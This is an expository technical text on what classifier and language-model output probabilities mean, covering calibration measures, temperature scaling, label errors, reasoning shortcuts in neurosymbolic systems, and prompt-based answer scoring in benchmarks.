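Nobody can check the four premises directly for real photographs, so people check one of their consequences, calibration. A model is calibrated if its output probabilities match observed frequencies. Several definitions of calibration exist, and they differ in how much of the output vector they cover. In the formulas below, p is the output vector for a random photograph and Y is the photograph's correct class.

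| Form | Condition |
|---|---|
| Top class | Among photographs whose largest entry is v, the predicted class is right with probability v |
| Each class | P(Y = k \| p_k = v) = v for every class k |
| Whole vector | P(Y = k \| p = v) = v_k for every vector v and every class k |

Guo and colleagues use the first form. Their example is that out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right.

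A model can be calibrated for its top class overall even if its probabilities are too low for one class and too high for another. Suppose the app prints "chicken" with 0.6 for 100 photographs and "duck" with 0.6 for another 100. If 70 of the first group are chickens and 50 of the second are ducks, then 120 of the 200 answers are right, which is 60 percent. But for a farmer who only cares about ducks, the app's "duck" answers are wrong half the time.

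Calibrating each class separately isn't enough either. In the following made-up example, the app returns one of three vectors.

| Output (chicken, duck, goose) | Photographs | Chickens | Ducks | Geese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 100 | 30 | 40 | 30 |

Of the 200 photographs with a chicken value of 0.5, 100 show chickens, and all the other values for single classes also match the frequencies. But when the app returns (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), geese are more common than chickens, so argmax picks the wrong class. The top class is also miscalibrated, since only 30 of the 100 photographs with a top value of 0.4 show a goose. Someone who calculates expected costs uses the whole vector, and so needs the strongest form of calibration, in which the whole vector matches the class frequencies. This form is also the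 hardest to verify, because with 1,000 classes hardly any two photographs have the same output vector, so there is no group of photographs in which to count how often each class occurs.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure for the top class is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into M bins by their top value and compares the average top value in each bin with the share of correct answers:

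$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n} \left| \mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m \right|$$

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, acc_m is the share of them that is right, and conf_m is their average top value. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{100}{200}\,|0.8 - 0.9| + \frac{100}{200}\,|0.6 - 0.6| = 0.05$$

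A related measure, the maximum calibration error, takes the largest gap, which is 0.1 here. It suits a clinic that can't tolerate a large gap in any one range, even when the average gap is small. A reliability diagram shows all the gaps by plotting accuracy against the top value for each bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

The ECE has weaknesses that matter when comparing published numbers. It doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. It also depends on how the predictions are binned. If 70 of the 100 predictions at 0.6 were right instead of 60, two separate bins would give an ECE of 0.1, but a single bin would give zero, because the average top value and the overall accuracy would both be 0.75.

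More basically, a calibrated model can be useless. Suppose half the birds on a farm are chickens, 30 percent are ducks and 20 percent are geese, and a program returns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for every photograph. It is perfectly calibrated in all three forms, because the one vector it returns matches the frequencies of the birds. But it gives the farmer no information about the particular bird in a photograph. Another model might also be calibrated while returning 0.95 for the correct kind of bird most of the time.

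Both models' outputs are correct frequencies for the same bird, one among all birds on the farm and the other among birds that look like this one. The probability that a bird is a chicken therefore depends on the comparison group, and calibration doesn't determine which group to use. Cross-entropy, however, is lower for the more informative model. The program that ignores the pixels has an average loss of 1.03, while a calibrated model that always returned 0.95 for its top class and 0.025 for each of the others would average about 0.23. Reporting a proper score along with the calibration error guards against mistaking an uninformative model for a good one.

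### Temperature scaling and the overconfidence of 2017

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that the neural networks of the time were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues later found that this was no longer true of larger networks. They trained image classifiers on six datasets and text classifiers on four, then measured the ECE with 15 bins on examples not used in training. Before any correction, most values were between 4 and 10 percent.

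| Data and network | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, LeNet 5 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet 110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet, ResNet 152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| House numbers, ResNet 152 | 0.44% | 0.17% |
| Reuters news, DAN 3 | 0.85% | 0.91% |

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017) found that a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate than LeNet, a small design from 1998, but much more overconfident. Calibration got worse when networks were made deeper or wider, when batch normalisation (a step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a similar range) was added, or when the penalty on large parameters was reduced. The paper does not claim that these changes caused the overconfidence.

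Temperature scaling, the correction in the last column, divides every logit by the same number T before softmax. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples set aside for this purpose. Halving the farmyard logits was temperature scaling with T = 2. We can therefore determine whether (0.502, 0.304, 0.194) is better than the original vector, but only by using the labelled examples.

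Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction that is linear in the logits and never changes the predicted class. A user who has only the softmax values can apply it by raising each value to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Mattei and Loureiro also show that the search for the best T is easy, but that if the classifier gets every set-aside example right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero. A small, lucky sample would then lead the developer to treat every prediction as certain.

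Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether two-class predictions were calibrated.

A single temperature can correct confidence that is too high or too low overall, but it can't fix errors in opposite directions. In the example with 70 correct "chickens" and 50 correct "ducks" at 0.6, the "chickens" need a lower temperature and the "ducks" a higher one. More flexible corrections can treat classes differently, but they need more data. Matrix scaling, which fits a separate weight for every pair of classes, raised the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53 to 25.49 percent. Mattei and Loureiro report that later versions with careful limits on the weights can perform about as well as temperature scaling.

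Recent work suggests that miscalibration remains a problem. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports that ordinary cross-entropy training gave an ECE of 7.34 percent on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and 11.10 percent on an unbalanced version with many pictures of some classes and few of others. Label smoothing gave slightly better accuracy than cross-entropy but a far higher ECE, 22.36 percent on the balanced data. The paper's own training method reached 6.21 percent on the balanced data and 1.82 percent on the unbalanced data, with almost unchanged accuracy. The 2017 results used different data, so comparing them with these can't show whether networks in general have become better calibrated. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) also treats training for accuracy and calibration together as a research problem.

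All these figures come from test data that resemble the training data. A low ECE on farmyard photographs is no evidence that the model is calibrated on photographs from another farm, or on ones where the beak is covered. For language models, researchers can also test whether calibration holds for the meanings of whole answers, not only for single tokens.

### Two kinds of uncertainty in one number

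A value of 0.66 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. The photograph may be too blurred for anyone to tell a chicken from a duck, in which case more training pictures wouldn't help. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Or the bird may be of a breed that was rare in the training data, and a network trained on more examples of that breed would have recognised it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

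The softmax vector doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In the ideal case of the four premises, it contains only aleatoric uncertainty, because the network has learned the true probabilities. A real network has learned from a limited sample, and many other parameter settings would have fitted that sample about as well. Denker and LeCun proposed computing the average and spread of the outputs consistent with the input and the training data. The spread measures the epistemic uncertainty.

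A rough modern version is to train several networks that differ only in their random starting parameters. Suppose five of them all return 0.66 for "chicken". The training data then seem to support that figure, and the uncertainty probably comes from the photograph. If they instead return 0.95, 0.90, 0.66, 0.50 and 0.29, the average is still 0.66, but the value depends heavily on which network the developer kept. A sharper picture could help a farmer who gets the first result, while a farmer who gets the second needs more training photographs of birds like hers. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence when the input is far from the training data. There, the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to each network separately, and all five can return values near 1 for the same wrong class.

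## What the class names refer to

When a network outputs "chicken: 66%" for a farmer's photograph, it is not obvious what the 66% is a probability of. To check whether such outputs are right 66 times in 100, the farmer has to decide which of the hundred photographs show chickens. Researchers usually rely on a dataset's labels for this, but the annotators who wrote them can be wrong. The network may also respond to something that neither the farmer nor the annotators had in mind.

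### Three candidates for the meaning of "chicken"

Position 0 could mean "chicken" as the designer defined it, for instance a live domestic fowl of any age. It could also mean whatever annotators called a chicken when they labelled the training pictures, or whatever feature of a photograph raises the first output, such as straw. These three meanings agree on most farmyard photographs, so people rarely have to choose between them.

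| Photograph | Chicken by the designer's definition? | Labelled "chicken"? | Chicken for a network that tracks straw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hen on straw | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hen on grass | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chick on grass | Yes | No, annotators took it for a duckling | No |
| Plastic hen on straw | No | Yes | Yes |
| Goose on straw | No | No | Yes |

Without the stipulation, nobody could call the labels or the network wrong. If "chicken" meant whatever raises the first output, the classifier could never misclassify a bird. If it meant whatever annotators call a chicken, the annotators who mistook the chick for a duckling would be right by definition. A farmer who complains that the app labeled her goose a chicken is relying on the stipulated meaning.

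A stipulation about what a class name refers to is only an intention, and it affects the model's parameters only through the labels. The labels affect the parameters only through whatever features the network picks up. The stipulation determines when an output is correct, but someone has to check separately how often the model's outputs are correct.

### Label errors

The argument that training produces probabilities is really about labels. If its four premises hold, the network returns the share of "chicken" labels among photographs like x. Write T for the true class and Y for the label. Then

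$$P(Y = k \mid x) = \sum_j P(Y = k \mid T = j, x)\, P(T = j \mid x)$$

Suppose a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a chicken or a duck. Annotators label all the chickens in such photographs correctly but label one in five of the ducks "chicken". The share of "chicken" labels is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. An ideal network trained on these labels returns 0.6, although the probability that the photograph shows a chicken is 0.5. A calibration test that uses labels from the same annotators would not reveal the difference.

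Label errors also distort measured accuracy. If 60 of 1,000 test photographs have the wrong label, a classifier that identifies every bird correctly scores 94 percent, while one that matches every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100 percent. Near the top of a benchmark, a higher score may therefore reflect closer agreement with the annotators rather than better recognition of birds.

Asking more people reduces some labeling errors. If three annotators each mislabel 10 percent of the pictures, independently and always with the same wrong name, their majority vote is wrong for 2.8 percent. If they all believe that chicks are ducklings, their vote will be wrong too, and correcting it requires someone with better evidence, such as the farmer who saw the eggs hatch.

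A network can learn how annotators applied a concept's name instead of the name's intended meaning. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from BDD-OIA, a dataset that describes each driving scene with 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the road is clear, and gives the correct driving actions. In many scenes where turning left was a correct action, the annotations marked the concepts needed for that action as absent. Models trained on the dataset also returned "absent" for those concepts, even when they were trained on the concept annotations, so their outputs matched the labels but not what the concept names mean.

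### Accurate labels for the wrong quantity

Labels can also be accurate but record something other than what the output's name suggests. Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra care to the patients who need it most. Its records contain costs but not need, so it trains a model to predict each patient's cost next year and displays the result as a "need score". Suppose also that two groups of patients are equally ill, but one lives far from the hospital and visits less often.

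| Group | Average number of chronic illnesses | Cost per patient next year | Offered extra care above €8,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives nearby | 4 | €10,000 | Yes |
| Lives far away | 4 | €6,000 | No |

A model that predicts every cost exactly would pass any test on cost records and still direct all the extra care to one of two equally ill groups. More cost records wouldn't help, because the mistake is in reading cost as need. Cost is a proxy here, meaning that it stands in for the quantity the hospital cares about.

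Social scientists call the missing property construct validity. A construct is something that can't be observed directly, such as need, poverty or intelligence, and a measurement has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct. The hospital has no record of patients' true needs to compare with its score, so it has to collect indirect evidence. It could check whether the score agrees with doctors' assessments and blood tests, whether the score depends on things that should be irrelevant, such as distance from the hospital, and whether it misses some kinds of need, such as untreated illness. The hospital should also look at who receives care when staff use the score.

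It is easier to say what "chicken" refers to than what "need" refers to, because a vet can determine a bird's species. People can reasonably disagree about whether "need" means how ill a patient is or how much she would benefit from treatment. A hospital has to choose one of these meanings before it can use data to check whether its score measures need.

### Whether the formal facts fix one reading

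All three candidates connect the output to something outside the network. A standard example from the philosophy of computation shows why the network's own structure isn't enough to determine what its outputs mean. An electrical device has two inputs and one output, each of which can have a high or a low voltage. Its output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading high as 1 | Reading high as 0 |
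|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| High | Low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low | High | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If high means 1, the device computes AND, because it returns 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it computes OR, because it returns 1 when at least one input is 1. Both interpretations fit every row, so measuring the voltages more carefully would not show which is right.

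The philosopher John Searle took the point to a greater extreme, claiming that the wall behind him implements Wordstar, an early word processor, if people may match states of the wall to states of the program however they like. The warning by d'Avila Garcez and Odense that a network could represent all possible knowledge depends on the same freedom. If a network always settles into one state, someone can choose any set of rules and map that state to exactly the situations in which those rules are true.

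One restriction is that a reading must make sense of the whole pattern of behaviour. This rules out reading the wall as running Wordstar, because someone has to invent the match state by state, and the match for one state doesn't determine the match for the next. It doesn't settle the choice between AND and OR, since each is a simple rule that covers all four rows. The restriction excludes contrived readings but leaves any that are related by a symmetry, such as exchanging high and low.

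Other replies appeal to something outside the device. d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe several that philosophers have used to defend the idea that the brain computes. One requires the relevant states to carry information about the outside world. Another requires the parts of the physical system to relate to each other as the parts of the computation do, which again fits both AND and OR. A third requires the computation to benefit the organism, and a brain gains nothing from "running" Wordstar.

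How the electrical device is used can settle what its inputs and output mean. Suppose each input goes high when someone turns a key, and a high output opens a safe. High then means "turned" on the inputs and "open" on the output, and the safe opens only when both keys are turned. Someone can still describe this with OR, by saying that the safe stays shut if at least one key is unturned, but the two descriptions now state the same fact and differ only in wording.

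A classifier's training history also helps to determine what its class names refer to. During training, photographs labelled "chicken" pushed up the output at position 0, which is a good reason to connect that position with chickens and not geese. But many of those photographs also showed straw, and the labels came from annotators with their own habits. The history therefore determines which name goes with which position more firmly than it determines what the network detects. Function is also a limited guide, because someone has to decide whose purpose counts. The hospital's score, for example, works well for an accountant who wants to forecast costs.

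d'Avila Garcez and Odense consider an encoding meaningful when it bears on the network's ability to learn its dataset. They add that nobody has yet produced general conditions for this.

### Rules that several readings satisfy

Neurosymbolic systems pass a network's outputs to logical rules. The rules contain names such as "pedestrian", and their author expects the network's outputs to match those names. Harnad (1990) used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the task of connecting symbols to what they stand for. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where a neurosymbolic system gives accurate final answers that comply with the rules but grounds its concepts incorrectly.

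Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network estimates the probability of each concept from a camera image, and the rule turns these into a decision:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(y \mid c)\, P(c \mid x)$$

Here c runs over the combinations of concepts, and P(y | c) is 1 when the rule gives decision y for that combination and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network returns 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", and the system treats the two as independent. The probability of "stop" is then 0.18 (both) + 0.72 (red light only) + 0.02 (pedestrian only) = 0.92. Swapping the two values gives the same total. If the training data give the correct decisions but not the correct concepts, the loss can't penalise a network that reports pedestrians as red lights.

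The mistake matters when someone reuses the network with another rule. Suppose the new rule lets an ambulance drive on in an emergency unless there is a pedestrian on the road. If the network labels a pedestrian as a red light, the rule lets the ambulance drive on.

The 2023 paper gives a formula for counting such readings when every concept is either present or absent. Let g be the true combination of concepts, α(g) the combination that the network reports and β the rule. A reading fits the training data if

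$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$$

for every g that occurs in them. For the car there are four combinations. The empty one must map to itself, since only that combination lets the car go. Each of the other three can map to any of three combinations that make it stop. That gives 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 readings, of which 26 are unintended.

Arithmetic tasks can be just as ambiguous. In an example from Marra and colleagues, a system receives three pictures, each of a handwritten digit, and the only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. The system can satisfy this by classifying every picture as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

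If the data are rich enough, very little extra information would rule this out. Suppose the pictures cover every sum of two digits up to 9, and the network gives every picture of the digit n the same reading, d(n). Since 0 + 0 = 0, d(0) must be 0. Since 1 + 1 = 2, d(2) must be twice d(1), and so on up to d(9), which must be nine times d(1). A reading can't be larger than 9, so d(1) must be 0 or 1. This leaves only the all-zero reading and the intended one, and one labelled picture of a 1 is enough to decide between them.

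Giving the system the correct sums doesn't always determine the digits either. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) writes one such task as four equations with five unknowns:

$$c_0 + c_6 = 6, \quad c_4 + c_6 = 10, \quad c_2 + c_8 = 10, \quad c_4 + c_8 = 12$$

Each unknown is the value that the network gives to pictures of one digit, so c₆ should be 6. Choosing any value for c₆ determines the rest. Six choices keep every value between 0 and 9, including this one, which turns every even digit into an odd one:

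| Picture of | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Unintended reading | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested a similar task with 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each containing either two even or two odd digits. They used F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of actual cases it detects. A score of 100 percent means no errors. Semantic Loss, a method that adds a penalty for breaking the rules, scored 99.3 percent on the sums and 0.2 percent on the digits. Random guessing would identify about 10 percent of the digits correctly, so a score this low suggests that the network had consistently given the digits other values.

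### How often shortcuts occur, and what prevents them

Shortcuts can also arise when no pairs of digits are missing. The 2023 team gave three methods training sets that contained every possible combination of concepts, and kept training until each method had produced 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly. One task was to add two digits. The other was to say whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, so each answer fits four combinations of bits.

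| Method | Models with a shortcut, three bits | Models with a shortcut, digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, which uses probabilities as in the car example | 100% | 96.7% |
| Semantic Loss | 100% | 82.9% |
| Logic Tensor Networks, which use degrees of truth | 100% | 100% |

When the team changed the networks so that each concept depended only on its own part of the input, the share fell to zero in every case. This is strong evidence that a network's design can exclude unintended readings, but whether it does depends on the task. Their later overview gives an example with two bits instead of three, which has the same symmetry as the electrical device. Swapping every 0 and 1 never changes whether the two bits differ, so a network that processes each bit separately can still have them reversed.

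Some rules make it harder for a network to confuse two classes. In *Logic of Hypotheses*, Bizzaro and Daniele (2025) trained a network on simulated aerial pictures labelled only with whether there was a risk of wildfire. Under their rule, there is enough fuel if the area is forest, or if it has dry vegetation and there is wind. The system receives the wind separately, so forest and dry vegetation have different effects and the network can't swap them without making errors. They report that it learned to recognise both accurately. Even this rule doesn't fully determine what the outputs mean, because if the area is forest, the value for dry vegetation never affects the answer.

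Training on several tasks at once can also rule out readings. For example, if a model is trained to add digits on two examples, a 4 and a 5 that sum to 9 and a 3 and a 2 that sum to 5, the sums also allow reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues suggest adding the products, 20 and 6, and write that only the intended reading then remains, but reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 gives the same sum and product, since neither depends on order. Also training the model on whether the first digit is larger than the second would rule out this reading.

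Checking for such shortcuts by hand soon becomes impractical. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking only whether two concept values can be swapped can miss shortcuts. The paper constructs a task where every such swap breaks a rule but a rotation of three or more values doesn't.

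*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) finds that the intended meanings of concepts are harder to learn from final labels alone when the system also has to learn the rules. The electrical device suggests one reason. If a network reverses all its concepts and its answer, and the learned rule uses OR in place of AND, the system behaves exactly like the original.

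### Labelling the concepts

The most direct remedy is concept supervision, which adds labels for the concepts themselves to the training data. On the driving scenes, it improved the concepts considerably but slightly reduced accuracy on the actions.

| Training of DeepProbLog on driving scenes | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |

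A developer who looked only at the actions would have chosen the first model. In the experiment with even and odd digits, concept labels alone raised Semantic Loss's score on the digits from 0.2 to 21.5 percent and left DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks near zero. Adding a term that encourages a model to use all the digits brought Logic Tensor Networks to 98.6 percent and DeepProbLog to 88.0 percent, but Semantic Loss only to 41.5 percent.

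If the concept labels are correct and cover every combination of concepts, and the network fits them all, only the intended reading remains. With fewer labels, a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still be wrong about others. Covering every combination takes a lot of labelling, since 21 yes-or-no concepts have over two million combinations, although many would never occur on a road. Developers can use a large pretrained model to supply the labels, but the labels may then contain that model's mistakes.

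Concept supervision also has the same problem as "chicken". It trains an output to match what annotators called a pedestrian, so the output reproduces their errors, as happened with the left turns. The network may still track a feature that often appears with pedestrians, such as a zebra crossing. To find out, someone has to test it on empty crossings and on people elsewhere on the road.

### Naming outputs after training

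Developers can also train a network first and name its outputs afterwards. Bizzaro and Daniele did this with a version of noughts and crosses in which handwritten digits replaced the marks. A 0 stood for X, a 1 for O and a 2 for an empty square. For each board, the system received nine pictures and a single label for whether X had won. A network returned three numbers with no assigned meaning for each picture, and a second part of the system learned a logical formula over them.

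After training, the researchers named each output unit X, O or blank according to which digits consistently made it respond. They could then translate the learned formula into a statement about the board and compare it with the correct one, which lists the eight ways to get three X's in a row. In their most successful setup, 4 of 30 training runs produced the fully correct formula.

The names here are empirical claims. If a unit responds to pictures of 0 and not to pictures of 1 or 2, "X" is a good name for it on this board. But the evidence comes only from those three digits, so the unit might respond to any closed loop, including the one in a 6. Training also doesn't require a unit for every name. The correct formula includes only X's, so the system can predict every winner without distinguishing O from an empty square.

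## Reading a language model's token probabilities as answers

A language model's label map assigns a token, or piece of text, to each position in the output vector. If the position for "Paris" has a softmax value of 0.35, the plain reading is that "Paris" comes next in the text with probability 0.35, which is a claim about the text rather than about France. Developers first train these models to predict the next token in a large collection of text, using cross-entropy loss, so the argument from proper scoring rules applies. At best, the value is the share of similar texts in which "Paris" comes next.

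Text isn't a representative sample of what is true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A model could predict text perfectly and still give "green" a probability far above the share of bananas that are green.

### From a token to an answer

Someone who wants to use these values to find the capital of France, and how likely the answer is to be right, has more to do:

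1. Write a prompt. "The capital of France is" and a quiz question with the same content resemble different texts, so they can produce different values.
2. Multiply the token probabilities of each answer. If "It" has probability 0.30, "is" then has 0.90, "Paris" 0.95 and stopping there 0.98, the answer "It is Paris" has probability 0.25. Without the last factor, the total would include every longer answer that begins the same way.
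3. Decide which strings give the same answer, and add their probabilities.
4. Decide what to do with strings that give no answer, such as "That depends".
5. Compare the resulting numbers with the facts over many questions.

Later training also changes the starting values. Developers usually continue with examples of good responses, still using cross-entropy, which makes the model predict what a helpful response would contain. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each response. As Wagner and Abend point out, the reward applies to single responses and not to a distribution, so the highest average reward comes from always giving the best-scoring response. A penalty for moving away from the earlier distribution limits this. If the penalty is β times the relative entropy between the new and old distributions, the ideal result is

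$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

Here p₀ is the distribution before this training and r is the reward. Suppose p₀ gives "Paris" 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.4, the reward for "Paris" is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The probability of "Paris" then rises to about 0.92. If the reward model wrongly gave "Lyon" the higher reward by the same margin, the probability of "Lyon" would rise to about 0.83. The new values no longer have the plain reading, because they depend on what people preferred as well as on the text.

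### Classification by prompt

A language model can serve as a classifier without a new output layer. In *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020), Schick and Schütze do this with a pattern and a verbalizer. The pattern turns an input into text with a gap, such as "It has a red comb and scratches in the dirt. This bird is a ___." The verbalizer is a table that assigns a different word to each class.

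*Few-Shot Text Generation with Pattern-Exploiting Training* (2020) gives the formula for the class probabilities, where P is the pattern, v the verbalizer and p_M the model's probability for a word in the gap:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_M(v(y) \mid P(x))}{\sum_{y'} p_M(v(y') \mid P(x))}$$

Suppose the model gives "chicken" 0.06, "duck" 0.03 and "goose" 0.01. Dividing each by their total gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which looks like the output of an ordinary classifier but leaves out the other 0.90 of the probability, including 0.20 for "hen". If the developer had chosen "hen" as the word for the chicken class, the result would have been about (0.83, 0.13, 0.04). Changing a word in a verbalizer therefore changes the class probabilities, unlike renaming position 0 in the farmyard classifier, which changes only the printed word.

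According to *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2020), a class's word should fit the gap if and only if that class is correct. "Hen" fails this test for a cockerel, and "bird" fails because it would fit all three classes. The method also fine-tunes the model on labelled examples, using cross-entropy on the class values. The usual argument for reading a classifier's outputs as class probabilities applies only after this fine-tuning. Before it, a class value of 0.6 means only that the class's word gets 60 percent of the total probability the model gives to the listed words.

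### Competition between wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied how other wordings of an answer take probability from the listed one. One of their examples asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the choices include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't listed, so "whirlpool bath", the correct choice, can score lower than "puddle". GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it ranked "U.S. of A." below "Canada".

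One method divides each answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase can then score highly if the question makes it much more likely than usual. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2 to 58.0 percent. On the easier questions of another science test, ARC, it lowered accuracy from 73.5 to 63.3 percent.

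To test whether competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed questions about causes and effects, so that the model scored the same sentence after each of two alternatives. Raw probability and the remedy then had identical accuracy, as they had to, because dividing two scores by the same number can't change their order. Holtzman and colleagues took this result as evidence that competition had lowered the accuracy of raw probability. It is more informative to compare raw accuracy before and after the reversal. It rose for four of the eight model sizes, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest, which went from 85.2 to 83.6 percent. The reversed sentences may be less natural, which could hide some benefit of removing competition, but the test gives only weak support for their explanation.

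Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, limited how much competition could matter. Let m be the total probability of the listed choices, and p₁ and p₂ the two highest values among them. Unlisted synonyms can't change the choice if

$$1 - m < p_1 - p_2$$

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for other strings, too little for synonyms of "puddle" to overcome the lead of 0.20. In the farmyard prompt, "chicken" leads by 0.03 and 0.90 is left for other strings, so synonyms could reverse the order.

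When the prompt listed the choices and included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5 percent of the answers from models tuned to follow instructions. For OPT 30B and one version of GPT-3, which lacked that tuning, listing the choices raised the probability on those choices but substantially lowered accuracy.

Evaluators still score answers without listing the choices, especially while a model is in training. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained English and Spanish models on the same documents in translation, so the models should have had the same knowledge. On the easier ARC questions, the smallest English model scored 71.6 percent by raw probability and its Spanish counterpart scored 66.3 percent. When these two models wrote their answers, they scored 33.1 and 33.2 percent. This suggests that wording caused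 much of the gap, although such low scores could also hide a real difference.

The team then rephrased the correct answers, kept the highest-scoring phrasing of each and left the wrong answers unchanged. Accuracy on ARC rose by about 8 to 14 points. Part of that gain comes from the method itself, because the best of several phrasings can never score lower than the original. A fairer version, which uses the best phrasing of every choice, reduced the gaps between models with the same knowledge. The team found similar effects of wording in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, so the problem persists in larger models.

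### The first token and the written answer

Many multiple-choice tests label the choices A to D, and evaluators compare the probabilities a model gives those letters as the first token of its response. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested six instruction-tuned models to see whether the most probable letter matched the choice in the full written response. A trained classifier identified the choice in each response. The table gives results for four of the models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

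| Model | Letter and written answer differ | Accuracy by written answer | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2, 7B | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral Instruct, 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

A model's token probabilities and its written answers can be about equally accurate yet disagree on many questions. The Mistral model's two accuracies are within half a percentage point of each other, but the letter read from its probabilities differs from its written answer on one question in ten. On survey questions about public issues, the smallest Llama model's mismatch rate reached 66.2 percent, partly because the model often refused to answer.

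A response may begin with "Sure", in which case the answer letters have little probability and the evaluator compares values that hardly affect the text. A response may also begin with a letter that isn't an answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. The prompt's format can also affect the letter probabilities. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question with the answer C, the largest Llama model's most probable letter was C about 85 percent of the time, while its written choices were spread more evenly.

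Newer models still show the mismatch. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares the two readings on a cybersecurity test. Gemma-4 scored 86.6 percent by token probability and 45.7 percent by written answer, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2 and 85.9 percent, so the choice of reading determines which model ranks higher.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the allowed replies. Qwen3 models tended to answer the quoted question first. For one of them, a letter was the most probable first token in 118 of 120 cases, and the five numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Rescaling the five probabilities to sum to one still produces a forecast, however small they are.

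Across three Qwen3 models, those forecasts had an average AUC of 0.49. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the team started the response with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62.

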